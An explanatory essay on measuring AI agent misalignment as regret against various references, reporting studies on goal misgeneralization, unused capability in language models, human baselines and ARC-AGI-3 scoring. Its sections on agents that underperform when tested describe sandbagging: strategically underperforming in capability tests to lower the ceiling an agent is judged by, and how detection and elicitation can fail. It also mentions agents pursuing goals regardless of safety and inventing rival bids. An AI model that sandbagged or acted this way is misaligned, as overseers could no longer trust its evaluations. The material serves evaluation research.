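Agents trained in the ordinary way on randomly drawn mazes misgeneralized the goal in both Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests until about 10% of the training mazes separated the goals. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough. The regret-based methods needed fewer such mazes in most cases, and in Cheese in the Corner 1% was enough for all of them. The most flexible adversary, which also edited stored mazes to make similar ones, produced robust agents in all three environments at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%, if it was given the true optimum.

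When the same adversary had to use the highest score so far, it did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. A mouse is unlikely to earn a high score by chance in a maze with only three chests, so the highest score so far can be well below the optimum. The regret from collecting too many keys then looks small, so the adversary passes over the mazes that would have corrected this behavior.

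High regret alone would not have shown that the mice had the wrong goal, because a mouse that can't find its way also has high regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore checked that the mice did well in ordinary mazes and measured how well they achieved the proxy goal in the test mazes. The mice scored high on the proxy goal in the mazes where they scored low on the true goal. An evaluator who finds high regret in some situation needs a similar check before attributing it to misalignment.

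The experiments also show why it helps to subtract the optimum. An unsolvable maze, where the cheese is walled off, gives a low score but no regret, because the best policy also earns 0 there. When the adversary looked for low scores rather than high regret, unsolvable mazes made up about 80% of its store for most training mixes, compared with about 18% of the ordinary training mazes. Mice trained this way failed even in ordinary mazes.

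A search for high regret can still get stuck if the reference knows more than the agent. Suppose the agent can't reduce its regret below 5 in one situation, a coin bet, while in another a wrong goal causes a regret of 3. The search will keep selecting the coin bet, where the agent has nothing left to learn. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) shows experimentally that training stagnates in such cases. The paper's method keeps improving the policy in other situations once the largest regret can't fall any further. An evaluator searching for failures can avoid the problem by using the feasible optimum as the reference.

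### When the best policy would remake the principal

In some tasks, the highest-scoring policy would affect the principal in ways she might not want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an agent that can change how a person behaves, by anything from manipulative advertising to coercive brain surgery. They define overriding her preferences as putting her in a situation where her own behaviour leads to high regret, judged by what she really wants.

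This definition covers manipulation, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that it covers much more, because regret has no natural zero or default. People make mistakes, so the agent's best action may be to make the person perfectly rational in pursuing her own goals. An agent that fails to do so also counts as overriding her preferences.

Suppose the principal gets a utility of 60 when the agent leaves her alone, 40 when it manipulates her, and 100 when it rewires her to plan perfectly. Manipulating her then has a regret of 60, leaving her alone has a regret of 40, and rewiring her has none.

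One reply is that the utility function must be incomplete. If the principal cares about making her own decisions, rewiring her is worth less than 100 and may be worth less than 60. Armstrong and Mindermann say that their formalism doesn't yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination". Another reply is to exclude such actions from Π, as with lying in the negotiation. Either way, the evaluator has to decide when help becomes interference, for example whether an agent may press a principal to save for retirement. Under the do-nothing baseline, leaving her alone would have zero regret, but the evaluator would have to define doing nothing.

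These replies also assume that the evaluator knows what the principal wants. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the evaluator can't learn this from her behaviour alone. Someone who pursues a goal with ordinary human mistakes behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite goal and makes whatever mistakes lead to the same actions. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two are about equally simple.

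If the principal's utility could be anything within given limits, every policy has a regret of at least half the largest possible under some utility function. Armstrong and Mindermann take this result from work by Everitt and colleagues. Suppose an agent chooses between two options, each of which might be worth anything from −1 to 1 to the principal. Picking one risks a regret of 2, while tossing a coin limits the worst expected regret to 1, and no policy can do better. An evaluator who infers the principal's utility from her choices therefore has to state what he assumes about her mistakes, because a low regret may depend on that assumption.

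### Whether weakness should count as regret

Agent B has the highest total regret in the example, 56, but it could have delivered only 2 more points if it had used all its abilities for the principal. Most people would not call it badly misaligned, because it is a weak agent doing nearly everything it can. Comparing it with the best possible policy counts its lack of ability as misalignment.

Whether that is a mistake depends on what the number is for. A principal who is choosing a negotiator misses 50 points with B whether B is unwilling or incapable, so she may reasonably want the figure to include both causes. But a developer who reported all 56 points as misalignment would mislead people about the remedy, because correcting B's goals could recover at most 2 points, and recovering the other 54 would require a more capable agent.

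Sourbut and colleagues offer a partial way to separate the causes. They measure alignment by how similar the agent's preferences are to its principal's, and capability by how well the agent pursues its own preferences. A skilled saboteur can therefore score high on capability and low on alignment, and a clumsy helper can do the opposite. Their upper bound on welfare regret counts individual mistakes and failures of cooperation separately, both as lack of capability. A remainder covers cases in which the agents' objectives weight the principals differently from the welfare measure.

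The bound limits the total regret but doesn't show how much of it came from misalignment. If the misalignment term is 30 and the other terms add up to 20, the regret is at most 50, but it might be only 10. In simulations with small random games, the principals' welfare rose as either alignment or capability improved, and alignment had the larger effect. The bounds were looser in larger games.

Sourbut and colleagues also found that capability is much harder to estimate from observations than alignment is. An observer sees what an agent achieved but may never see the better or worse results it could have achieved. An evaluator could learn from B's negotiation records that it reached 50, but would need further tests to discover that its limit was 52.

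## Comparing the agent with the best it could have done

To leave an agent's lack of ability out of the figure, an evaluator uses its capability ceiling as the reference. If K is the ceiling, then

$$\text{shortfall} = K - V(\text{agent})$$

In this sense, an agent is misaligned to the extent that it leaves its own abilities unused for the principal. Regret against the best possible policy is the shortfall plus the value that lay beyond the agent's ability:

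$$V(\text{best}) - V(\text{agent}) = [V(\text{best}) - K] + [K - V(\text{agent})]$$

Over both tasks of the invented example, the split looks like this:

| | Regret against the best possible policy | Part beyond the agent's ability | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent B | 56 | 54 | 2 |
| Agent C | 33 | 22 | 11 |
| Agent A | 41 | 10 | 31 |

B moves from last place to first, and A drops to last. A could have delivered 100 of the 110 points available but delivered only 69. Its developer should find out what keeps it from using its abilities.

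The shortfall is a poor guide to which agent to use, since B has the smallest shortfall and also the lowest value. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a "cheese-craving stone" as a problem case for definitions of goal-directedness. The stone can't move, so it never fetches any cheese, but its shortfall is zero because it couldn't have done any better.

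### An early definition for language models

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) applied this idea to Codex, an OpenAI language model that writes code. The paper calls a system misaligned if people want it to do a task and it is "capable" of the task but "chooses" not to do it, and just incompetent if it lacks the ability.

An appendix replaces the words in quotation marks with conditions that researchers can test. A model counts as capable of a task if someone can get it to do the task by rewording the prompt, changing its internals, or fine-tuning it on far less data than its original training. The technique has to draw on an ability the model already has. A model also counts as capable if it can do another task that requires the same ability. It counts as misaligned only if it is capable of producing the output the user prefers and of telling when the user prefers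 it.

The researchers gave Codex 158 programming problems, each preceded by three solved examples. The example solutions were correct in one version and contained subtle bugs in the other, such as a loop that stops one step early. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap was wider in larger models. Instructing it to write correct code helped only a little. The score after correct examples shows what the model could do, so the gap between the two scores estimates how far it fell short after the buggy ones.

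One objection is that the buggy examples may have confused the model, so that it couldn't write good code after seeing them. The paper argues that this is unlikely to explain much, because Codex was trained on GitHub code that contains many bugs of the same kind. The conclusion also depends on the assumption, which the paper didn't test, that a little fine-tuning would teach the model to recognize the instruction to write correct code.

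### Estimating a ceiling from subtasks

Codex's ceiling came from the same task with a better prompt. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, instead estimate it from a model's performance on parts of the task. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

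$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{agent}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{ceiling}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

Here R is the return, the sum of the rewards in the task. The first term in the denominator is the highest expected return of any policy at the agent's level of capability. An agent scores 1 if it uses its abilities fully, 0 if it does the same as a random policy, and below 0 if it does worse.

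If the return is the principal's utility, then 1 − GD is the shortfall divided by the distance from random play to the ceiling. In the negotiation, where random play is worth 0, B's GD is 50/52, or 0.96, C's is 0.94, and A's is 0.67.

Everitt and colleagues tested language models in a simulated world of blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. They used four tasks:

- Information Gathering asks for the tallest possible tower of two blocks. The model can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but the readings have random errors with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height.
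- Cognitive Effort tells the model the heights and asks it to divide all the blocks between two towers so that the lower tower is as high as possible.
- Plan and Execute also requires the model to build the towers. Each action has a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and each reply from the environment has a 20% chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
- The Combined Task withholds the heights, so the model has to measure, plan and build.

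To find a model's ceiling in Information Gathering, they first asked it to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated how well it would do in the full task if it estimated heights just as accurately. Each round of the simulation took the true heights from a real run, added a recorded error to each, and stacked the two blocks with the highest estimates.

Suppose the true heights are 9, 8 and 7.5 cm and the simulation draws errors of −0.2, −0.4 and +0.3. The estimates are then 8.8, 7.6 and 7.8, so the simulated model stacks the first and third blocks. Its tower is 16.5 cm tall, when 17 cm was possible. The average tower height over 10,000 rounds is the estimated ceiling, and stacking two blocks at random gives the average for random play.

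The other simulations combine more subtasks. In Cognitive Effort, the simulation generates as many arrangements of the blocks as the model listed when asked, then adds the model's errors in judging them and in picking the best one. For tasks that involve building, the simulation also adds the model's errors in building an arrangement it was given.

Small errors in the estimated ceiling can change the score a lot when random play does nearly as well as the ceiling. Suppose the ceiling averages 16.8 cm, random play 16.3 cm and the model's real towers 16.6 cm. The model then scores 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. If the estimated ceiling were 1 mm lower, the model would score 0.3/0.4, or 0.75.

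### How much ability the models left unused

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. They ran each model with 30 random seeds on every task and subtask, using 3, 4 and 5 blocks. Most models didn't fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall slightly short in Information Gathering and the Combined Task, but the difference was too small to be certain.

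The models often took too few measurements. All of them measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a suboptimal tower without taking any more.

Taking fewer measurements doesn't always lower the return. In another run, the same model measured each of four blocks once, then measured the two that looked tallest three more times each. It averaged 2.5 readings per block and still stacked the right pair. The formula handles this correctly because it uses returns, not the number of measurements.

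The Plan and Execute results show how using the ceiling as a reference differs from using the global optimum. No model did the task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored close to 1 because they built about as well in the full task as when they only had to build. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built almost perfectly when that was their only task, but did no better than the other models in the full task, so they scored lower.

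The models ranked in roughly the same order in all four tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a separate test where a tower of 15 blocks fell over and the model could rebuild it or give up. This suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model, although every test involved blocks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results in Information Gathering, but they stayed well below the ceiling.

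Newer models have since replaced all eight, so the scores show how models performed in early 2025. Everitt and colleagues also tried reasoning models, but these often invented the environment's replies.

Later studies have measured related gaps in other ways. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) compares a model's written reasoning with its next action to find cases where the model works out the right choice but doesn't make it, which the paper calls the "knowing-doing gap". *PaperGuide* (2026) ran a similar test on two small models that had to choose repeatedly among three options with unknown payoffs. When their reasoning was correct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made the right choice 41.6% of the time and the paper's own model 50.3%. But their reasoning was correct in only 13.7% and 16.5% of steps, respectively, so both models were held back mainly by a lack of ability.

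In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids with walls. It did worse when the grids were larger or had more walls, which could easily be a lack of ability. When it had to fetch a key to open a door on the way, it reached the goal in every run. In a simpler and more informative test, the researchers removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. These detours look like unused ability, since the model had managed the harder version. They did little harm, however, because it still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs.

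### Why pursuing a given goal is not alignment

Everitt and colleagues measure how fully a model pursues the goal in its prompt, which may not be what the principal wants. An agent prompted to negotiate the lowest price could score close to 1 by inventing rival bids, which would harm a principal who cares about honesty.

*Just Do It!?* (2025) tested computer-use agents on tasks designed to reveal whether they would pursue a goal regardless of feasibility, safety or reliability. On average, they showed this intention 80.8% of the time. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-11B, carried it through in only 21.1% and 17.7% of cases, which *Just Do It!?* attributes to limited ability, not better alignment. An agent can therefore look safer than it is because it fails to carry out what it intends, and strong goal-directedness can make an agent more dangerous.

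An evaluator can avoid rewarding such behaviour by using the principal's utility as the return. That utility also has to include the costs of the agent's work. For a block 8 cm high, a single reading has a standard deviation of 0.8 cm, the average of four readings 0.4 cm and the average of sixteen 0.2 cm. A principal who pays for every reading may prefer the agent to stop at four. Measurements are free in the blocks tasks, so the tasks would overstate the shortfall for such a principal. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish quickly, which could conflict with measuring carefully.

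Sourbut and colleagues also use a very similar formula, but to measure an agent's capability. They define capability by where the agent's result lies between the worst and the best it could get, given what the other agents do. Because they use the agent's own utility and consider every strategy available in the game, a result below the best means that the agent is bad at getting what it wants. For Everitt and colleagues, who use the given goal and consider only what the model is able to do, it means that the model left abilities unused. An evaluator who reports a score of this form has to say whose utility they used and how they chose the maximum.

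Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat, and we may not be able to tell which from its behaviour. This is a serious problem for discovering an agent's goals, but less serious for measuring the shortfall, which requires only the principal's utility and the agent's ceiling. However, a large shortfall shows only that the agent could have done better for the principal, not what it was pursuing instead.

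### When the estimated ceiling is wrong

A ceiling estimated from subtasks will be too high if the agent lacks the ability to combine them. For example, an agent might be good at guessing a supplier's lowest price and at writing persuasive messages, but bad at deciding when to make an offer. A simulation that assumes good timing would count this weakness as unused ability.

Language models can have the information they need and still fail to use it well. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) cites earlier work showing that models often answer every part of a question correctly but fail the question as a whole. In its own tests, one model understood the state of a simulated household almost perfectly, but its score rose by 16 points when the researchers told it what to aim for next. Giving it more facts didn't have this effect. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) also finds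 that some failures come from how agents turn information into action, but its measurements can't identify the cause of each failure.

Everitt and colleagues checked their logs and found that the models nearly always had the right idea of how to combine the subtasks, though in three of the four tasks some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. To test whether long conversations hurt performance, they also led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they did the full task on their own, so conversation length can't be the whole explanation. But this guidance also did the planning for the models, so this result alone doesn't rule out poor planning as a cause.

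The ceiling will be too low if the agent doesn't do its best on the subtasks. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks require less goal-directedness than long ones. They acknowledge that a model might try harder on the larger task, or notice mistakes in one step while working on the next.

If the agent scores above 1 by more than chance can explain, the estimated ceiling must be too low, because the agent's own policy is within its abilities and its value can't exceed the true ceiling. The estimate can still be wrong when the score is below 1. B scores 0.96 in the negotiation with a ceiling of 52, and that score gives no sign of an error.

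Suppose B's true ceiling in the negotiation is 95. Its shortfall there is then 45 instead of 2, although its behaviour is the same. The table shows how this affects two rankings. One uses the total shortfall in points, and the other divides each shortfall by the distance from random play to the ceiling, then takes the mean over the two tasks.

| | Total shortfall | Mean share unused | Total shortfall if B's ceiling is 95 | Mean share unused if B's ceiling is 95 |
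|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent B | 2 | 0.02 | 45 | 0.24 |
| Agent C | 11 | 0.41 | 11 | 0.41 |
| Agent A | 31 | 0.22 | 31 | 0.22 |

B falls from first place to last in points, but only to second by mean share, just behind A. C comes last by mean share in either case because it delivered 2 of the 8 points it could have reached in the travel task, and mean share gives that task the same weight as the negotiation.

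### Agents that underperform when tested

The estimate of B's ceiling might be too low because B deliberately did badly on the tests used to measure it. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) defines sandbagging as strategic underperformance during evaluation, as distinct from ordinary failure and from refusing a request for safety reasons. Developers can train a model to sandbag, often for research, or the behavior can emerge from what the model has learned.

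Sandbagging is a particular threat to this reference because an agent can lower the standard it is judged against by underperforming in capability tests. If B can reach 95 but never gets above 52 in a capability test, a result of 50 looks close to its best. Its regret against the best possible policy is still 50, since that reference doesn't depend on B's test results. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that sandbagging is hard to detect because it is relative to a capability that may be unknown.

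An agent can reveal hidden ability by doing too badly. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a test that neuropsychologists use to find patients who feign memory problems or other symptoms. Someone who doesn't know the answers to multiple-choice questions will get about as many right as they would by guessing. To score far lower, they have to recognize the right answers and avoid them. If there are two options per question, an agent that is right 10% of the time could be right 90% of the time by switching every answer. A strongly negative score in Everitt and colleagues' formula can be a similar sign of hidden ability.

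But an agent that underperforms on purpose often doesn't score below chance. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes a pilot study in which researchers instructed small language models to underperform. No model scored significantly below chance in any of the 12 test conditions. A more capable agent could also avoid detection by imitating a weaker one.

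### What elicitation can establish

Elicitation means trying to bring out an agent's full ability, for example with better prompts, better tools or further training. Researchers often test elicitation methods on "password-locked" models, which they have trained to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. Entering the password shows what the model can do, so researchers can measure how much of the hidden ability a method recovers without it.

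In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and another team tried to identify those two. The second team classified only one model correctly when it could not train the models, and two when it could. Prompting was unreliable, but training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored the full performance of both underperforming models. The same training sometimes improved the honest models too.

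That last result makes it harder to catch sandbaggers but matters less for estimating a ceiling. If one demonstration raises an honest model's score, the model probably had some unused ability too, perhaps because it had misunderstood the answer format. An evaluator would count that unused ability in the shortfall, but should not infer that the model was hiding it.

The demonstration also had to come from the task on which the models were underperforming, since training on other tasks did not restore their performance. This limits the method to tasks for which the evaluator already has a correct solution. Taylor and colleagues used questions with clear answers, but an evaluator may not have a demonstration of the best possible negotiation.

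Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, recovered between 94% and 101% of the hidden performance of eleven password-locked models by setting an internal signal close to its level when a model answers honestly. The relevant signal depended on whether a model underperformed because of a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a correction for one cause may not work for another.

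It is unclear how far such successes carry over to agents that nobody has locked on purpose. Taylor and colleagues warn that hidden abilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from models that underperform because of their own goals. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues more generally that when a test model's ability is trivial to elicit, success reflects a weak test model rather than a strong method.

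Even a good method establishes only a lower bound. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) describes this as a commonplace of AI evaluation. If B reaches 52 on average under some prompt, its ceiling is at least 52, but no number of failed attempts to get more out of it proves that 95 is impossible. (A single lucky run doesn't count, since the ceiling is an expected value.)

The bound also depends on who tests the model and how. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) notes that a third party with better tools or more computing power may get more out of a model than its developer did, and argues that developers should disclose the conditions under which they tested it. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the evaluation organization METR found in 2024 that, on some agentic tasks, differences in elicitation changed the results much more than differences between model versions did.

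If the ceiling is a lower bound, so is the shortfall. There is an upper bound as well, because no agent's ceiling can be higher than the value of the best possible policy. The true shortfall therefore lies somewhere between the measured shortfall and the regret against that policy. Suppose the ceilings in the example are only the best average results that testers managed to elicit:

| | Smallest possible shortfall | Largest possible shortfall |
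|---|---|---|
| Agent B | 2 | 56 |
| Agent C | 11 | 33 |
| Agent A | 31 | 41 |

The evaluator can be confident that A left at least 31 points unused. B may have left almost nothing unused, or more than either of the others. Further testing can raise the numbers in the first column but can't lower those in the second, so it could show that B was holding back but never prove that B was doing its best.

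## Comparing the agent with a human

A principal deciding whether to use an agent at all needs to know how well a person would do the task instead, which makes the human baseline the natural reference. Unlike the capability ceiling, this baseline doesn't depend on the agent's test results, so the agent can't lower it by underperforming on tests.

In the invented example, the human reaches 70 in the negotiation and 6 in the travel task, or 76 in total. Total regret against the human is −1 for C, 7 for A and 22 for B. If the principal had to give both tasks to one agent or to the human, she should choose C, which beats the human by only 1. C's regret is −5 in the negotiation but 4 in the travel task. She would do better to use C for the negotiation and give the travel task to the human, for a total of 81, or to A, for a total of 84. An evaluator should therefore report regret against the human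 for each task if the principal can divide the work.

### Which human to use

Let's say the 70 belongs to a professional negotiator of ordinary skill. Suppose also that the principal would reach 45 if she negotiated herself, after subtracting the value of her time, and that the best negotiator in the country would reach 95. The regrets in the negotiation are then:

| Reference | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
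|---|---|---|---|
| Principal acting alone (45) | −15 | −5 | −30 |
| Typical professional (70) | 10 | 20 | −5 |
| Best expert (95) | 35 | 45 | 20 |

All three agents do better than the principal, but none does better than the expert. So the claim that A negotiates better than a human is true only if the human is the principal.

Someone who would otherwise do the job herself should use her own result as the reference. A company deciding whether to give the work to an agent or an employee should use a typical employee's result. The best expert is the right reference for testing a claim that an agent is superhuman, but rarely for deciding whether to use it, because most principals couldn't hire that expert.

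The value of a hired human should be net of his fee. It also reflects his misalignment, since Jensen and Meckling's residual loss arises with human agents too. If a typical travel agent steers customers towards hotels that pay him a commission, a software agent that does so to the same extent has no regret relative to him.

The principal might also work with the agent, in which case the evaluator can compare the value they achieve together with the value the principal achieves alone. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, criticize current evaluations for focusing on superhuman performance by AI systems acting autonomously. An agent that performs worse than a professional when working alone may still help a professional a great deal.

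### When a misaligned agent is still worth using

People often delegate to someone whose interests differ from theirs, such as a financial adviser who charges high fees. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) analyses when this is rational. The principal compares what she expects to get by delegating with what she expects to get by deciding herself. Which is better depends on how well the agent's values match hers, how accurate its beliefs are, and which acts are available to it (its reach).

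In one of the paper's examples, Alice may open a box that contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225 with equal probability. The average is −$12.50, so she leaves it closed and gets nothing. Bob can first look into a different box and learn one amount that isn't in Alice's. But he values an amount by its square root, so a loss of $400 counts as −20 for him and a gain of $100 as 10.

If Bob sees the −$400 in the other box, he opens Alice's, as she would want. He also opens it if he sees the $25. The remaining amounts count as −20, 10 and 15 for him, which add up to 5, although the amounts themselves add up to −$75. In the other cases he leaves the box closed. Alice's expected payoffs are:

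| Who decides | Alice's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Alice | $0 |
| Bob | $22.92 |
| Someone with Bob's information and Alice's values | $29.17 |

Bob's misalignment costs Alice $6.25, but his information is worth more than that to her, so his regret against her acting alone is −$22.92. Herrmann and colleagues also have Alice pay Bob a $50 fee and conclude that she should still delegate, but their scores leave out some or all of the fee. If she pays it whatever Bob does, delegating leaves her about $27 worse off on average than acting alone, so she should decide for herself.

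Misalignment can also outweigh better information. In another of their examples, the box contains −5, 3 or 8, so Alice opens it and expects 2. An agent with her values and Bob's information would earn her 2.33 on average. But Bob is equally likely to get 4 more than Alice from an open box or 3 less. If he gets 4 more, he always opens the box, and if he gets 3 less, he opens it only after seeing that the −5 is not in it. Alice therefore expects 1.92 from delegating, slightly less than from deciding herself.

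To isolate the effect of reach, Herrmann and colleagues give Alice and Bob the same beliefs and values but different boxes. Alice may face any of three boxes, with expected payoffs of 2, 0 and −1.67. She leaves the last one closed, so her average is 0.67. Bob may also face two others, with expected payoffs of 2.5 and 5, which raises his average to 1.9. Alice could pay him 1 to act for her and still gain. Even an agent that tries to minimize her payoff is worth using if its worst option is better for her than her best one. But greater reach can also do harm if it gives the agent access to much worse options.

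An evaluator who gives the human and the agent the same tasks will miss this effect. Suppose an agent negotiates exactly as well as a person but can contact a thousand suppliers in an afternoon. In a test with one fixed supplier, its regret against the person is zero. If the principal would let the agent choose the supplier in practice, the test should also let it choose.

Performing better than a human on average doesn't justify delegating every decision to an agent. Herrmann and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a principal who would delegate any possible decision to an agent must be willing to adopt its preferences between options once she learns its beliefs and values. Few agents will meet that condition, so favourable regret against a human baseline supports using the agent only for the kinds of task tested.

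### Comparing the agent with the principal's orders

An agent may be able to do things the principal can't, such as searching every flight in seconds. Comparing the agent with the principal acting alone then mixes the quality of its decisions with the usefulness of its tools. To separate the two, the evaluator can compare the agent with a reference agent that has the same tools but does exactly what the principal orders.

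Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, make this comparison for a robot whose owner knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order. They define the robot's "autonomy advantage" as

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[R(\text{robot's action}) - R(\text{ordered action})]$$

where R is the reward to the owner. This is regret against the obedient robot with the sign reversed.

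Their robot uses past orders to infer what the owner wants, then takes the action that seems best for her. In the simplified setting they study, where each decision is independent of the last, the best possible robot of this kind never has a negative advantage if its model of her is correct. It obeys every order only if she never makes a mistake. As it learns, its advantage approaches the amount she would have lost through her mistakes. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can gain for her, but the longer it takes to learn, because her orders are less informative.

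A wrong model can turn this advantage into a loss. Suppose a traveller dislikes night flights, but the booking agent's model of her preferences leaves out departure times. The agent may treat her orders for expensive daytime flights as mistakes and keep booking cheap night flights. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots whose models left out something that mattered to the owner sometimes did worse than an obedient robot. Robots whose models included everything relevant plus some irrelevant details still did better than the obedient one. Another robot obeyed the first ten orders while checking whether its model fitted them, and kept obeying if it didn't. This reduced the loss when its model was incomplete.

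Regret measured against following the principal's orders can show whether an agent should override her. If this regret is negative, the agent's departures from her orders benefit her on average. A negative result doesn't show that she would approve of them, unless her utility includes how much she minds being overruled.

### Human-normalized scores

Points in different tasks may not be comparable, so evaluators often divide by a human's result. With random play as the floor, the human-normalized score is

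$$\text{score} = \frac{V(\text{agent}) - V(\text{random})}{V(\text{human}) - V(\text{random})}$$

An agent that matches the human scores 1, and random play scores 0. One minus the score is the agent's regret against the human, divided by the difference in performance between the human and random play.

The score became popular in research on agents that learn to play Atari video games. A good player may earn 20 points in one game and tens of thousands in another, so an average of raw scores would mostly reflect a few high-scoring games. The original human baselines came from testers who had practised the games only briefly. When researchers later used world records instead, the same agents that had beaten the testers in most games scored below the record in most of them.

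The invented example shows the same effect. Suppose the best expert reaches 95 in the negotiation and 10 in the travel task. A's mean score looks superhuman when measured against the typical human, at 1.18, but is only 0.77 against the expert.

Some benchmarks compare an agent's score with a human's without first subtracting a baseline, such as the score of random play. *AI GameStore*, a collection of games, divides an agent's points by the median human's, as *VISTA* (2026) explains. If random play earned 40 points in a game and the median human earned 50, an agent with 45 points would score 90%, although it would be only halfway from random play to the human.

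Evaluators also have to decide whether to cap the score at human level. Without a cap, an agent can make up for failures in some tasks by far exceeding the human in others. With a cap, they ignore any value above the human's. The table shows both versions for the example:

| | Negotiation | Travel | Mean | Mean with scores capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.86 | 1.50 | 1.18 | 0.93 |
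| Agent B | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Agent C | 1.07 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

C is slightly ahead of B without the cap and slightly behind with it, only because the cap removes the 5 points by which C beat the human in the negotiation. A cap of 1.05 or more would leave C ahead. If those 5 points are worth something to the principal, a cap of 1 leaves out part of what she would gain from C. The cap is more appropriate when she needs the agent to be at least as good as a human in every task, and a surplus in one can't compensate for a failure in another.

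### How ARC-AGI-3 defines human performance

*ARC-AGI-3*, a benchmark of 135 simple puzzle games, shows how these choices work in practice. It measures skill at unfamiliar games rather than regret or misalignment. The player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions this takes.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, paid members of the public to play the games in San Francisco. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduces the benchmark, explains how it turned their results into a baseline. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by the number of actions they used and takes the middle person, or the slower of the middle two. If h is that person's number of actions and a is the agent's, the level score is

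$$\min\left(1.15,\; \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels have more weight, so an agent that completes only the first four of five levels can score at most 67% for the game.

The formula printed in the paper applies the 1.15 cap before squaring, which would allow a level score of 1.32. But the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%, and *VISTA*, which uses the official scoring program, applies the cap after squaring, as above.

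The baseline is closer to what a typical successful player achieved than to what a typical tester did, because anyone who failed a level drops out of that level's ranking. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers the 25 public games, reports that people solved the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. In one game, only 2 of 12 succeeded. So "humans solve 100% of the games" means that at least two people solved each game. Many testers would score far below 100% themselves.

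An earlier version of the benchmark used the second-best player on each level as the baseline and capped each level's score at 100%. ARC Prize found that luck could decide who set such a demanding baseline. The cap also meant that someone who beat the baseline on every level but one still scored less than 100%. Switching to the median player and a cap of 115% raised both human and AI scores by about half a percentage point.

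When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. Astra used ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. This harness lets the model keep notes as it plays. With a different harness, Astra scored 99.9%, according to EconoTimes (2026).

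The human baseline was the same in both cases, so the way the agent was set up can matter as much as the choice of human. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives another example, in which the settings let the older model GPT-5.6 Sol retain its earlier reasoning and compress a long history. Human testers can remember what they were thinking a few moves ago, so a harness that discards a model's reasoning puts the model at a disadvantage. An evaluator who wants to know whether to use an agent should test it with the setup the principal would use.

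The score also leaves out time and money, which may matter to a principal. A model's reasoning doesn't count as an action, however long it takes. Astra's run with the standard harness cost $26,000, or about $470 for each of the 55 games in that test set. Human testers got $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, so they cost about $20 or less per game, excluding the cost of running the testing centre. A principal who had to pay for the work might prefer the humans even if the agent needed fewer actions.

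### What to report about the human baseline

"Human level" can mean many things, so readers need to know who the humans were. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models on chemistry and biology, recommends stating how many people took part, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, and their results. It also recommends describing the conditions of their test, including the resources they could use, and any differences from the AI's test.

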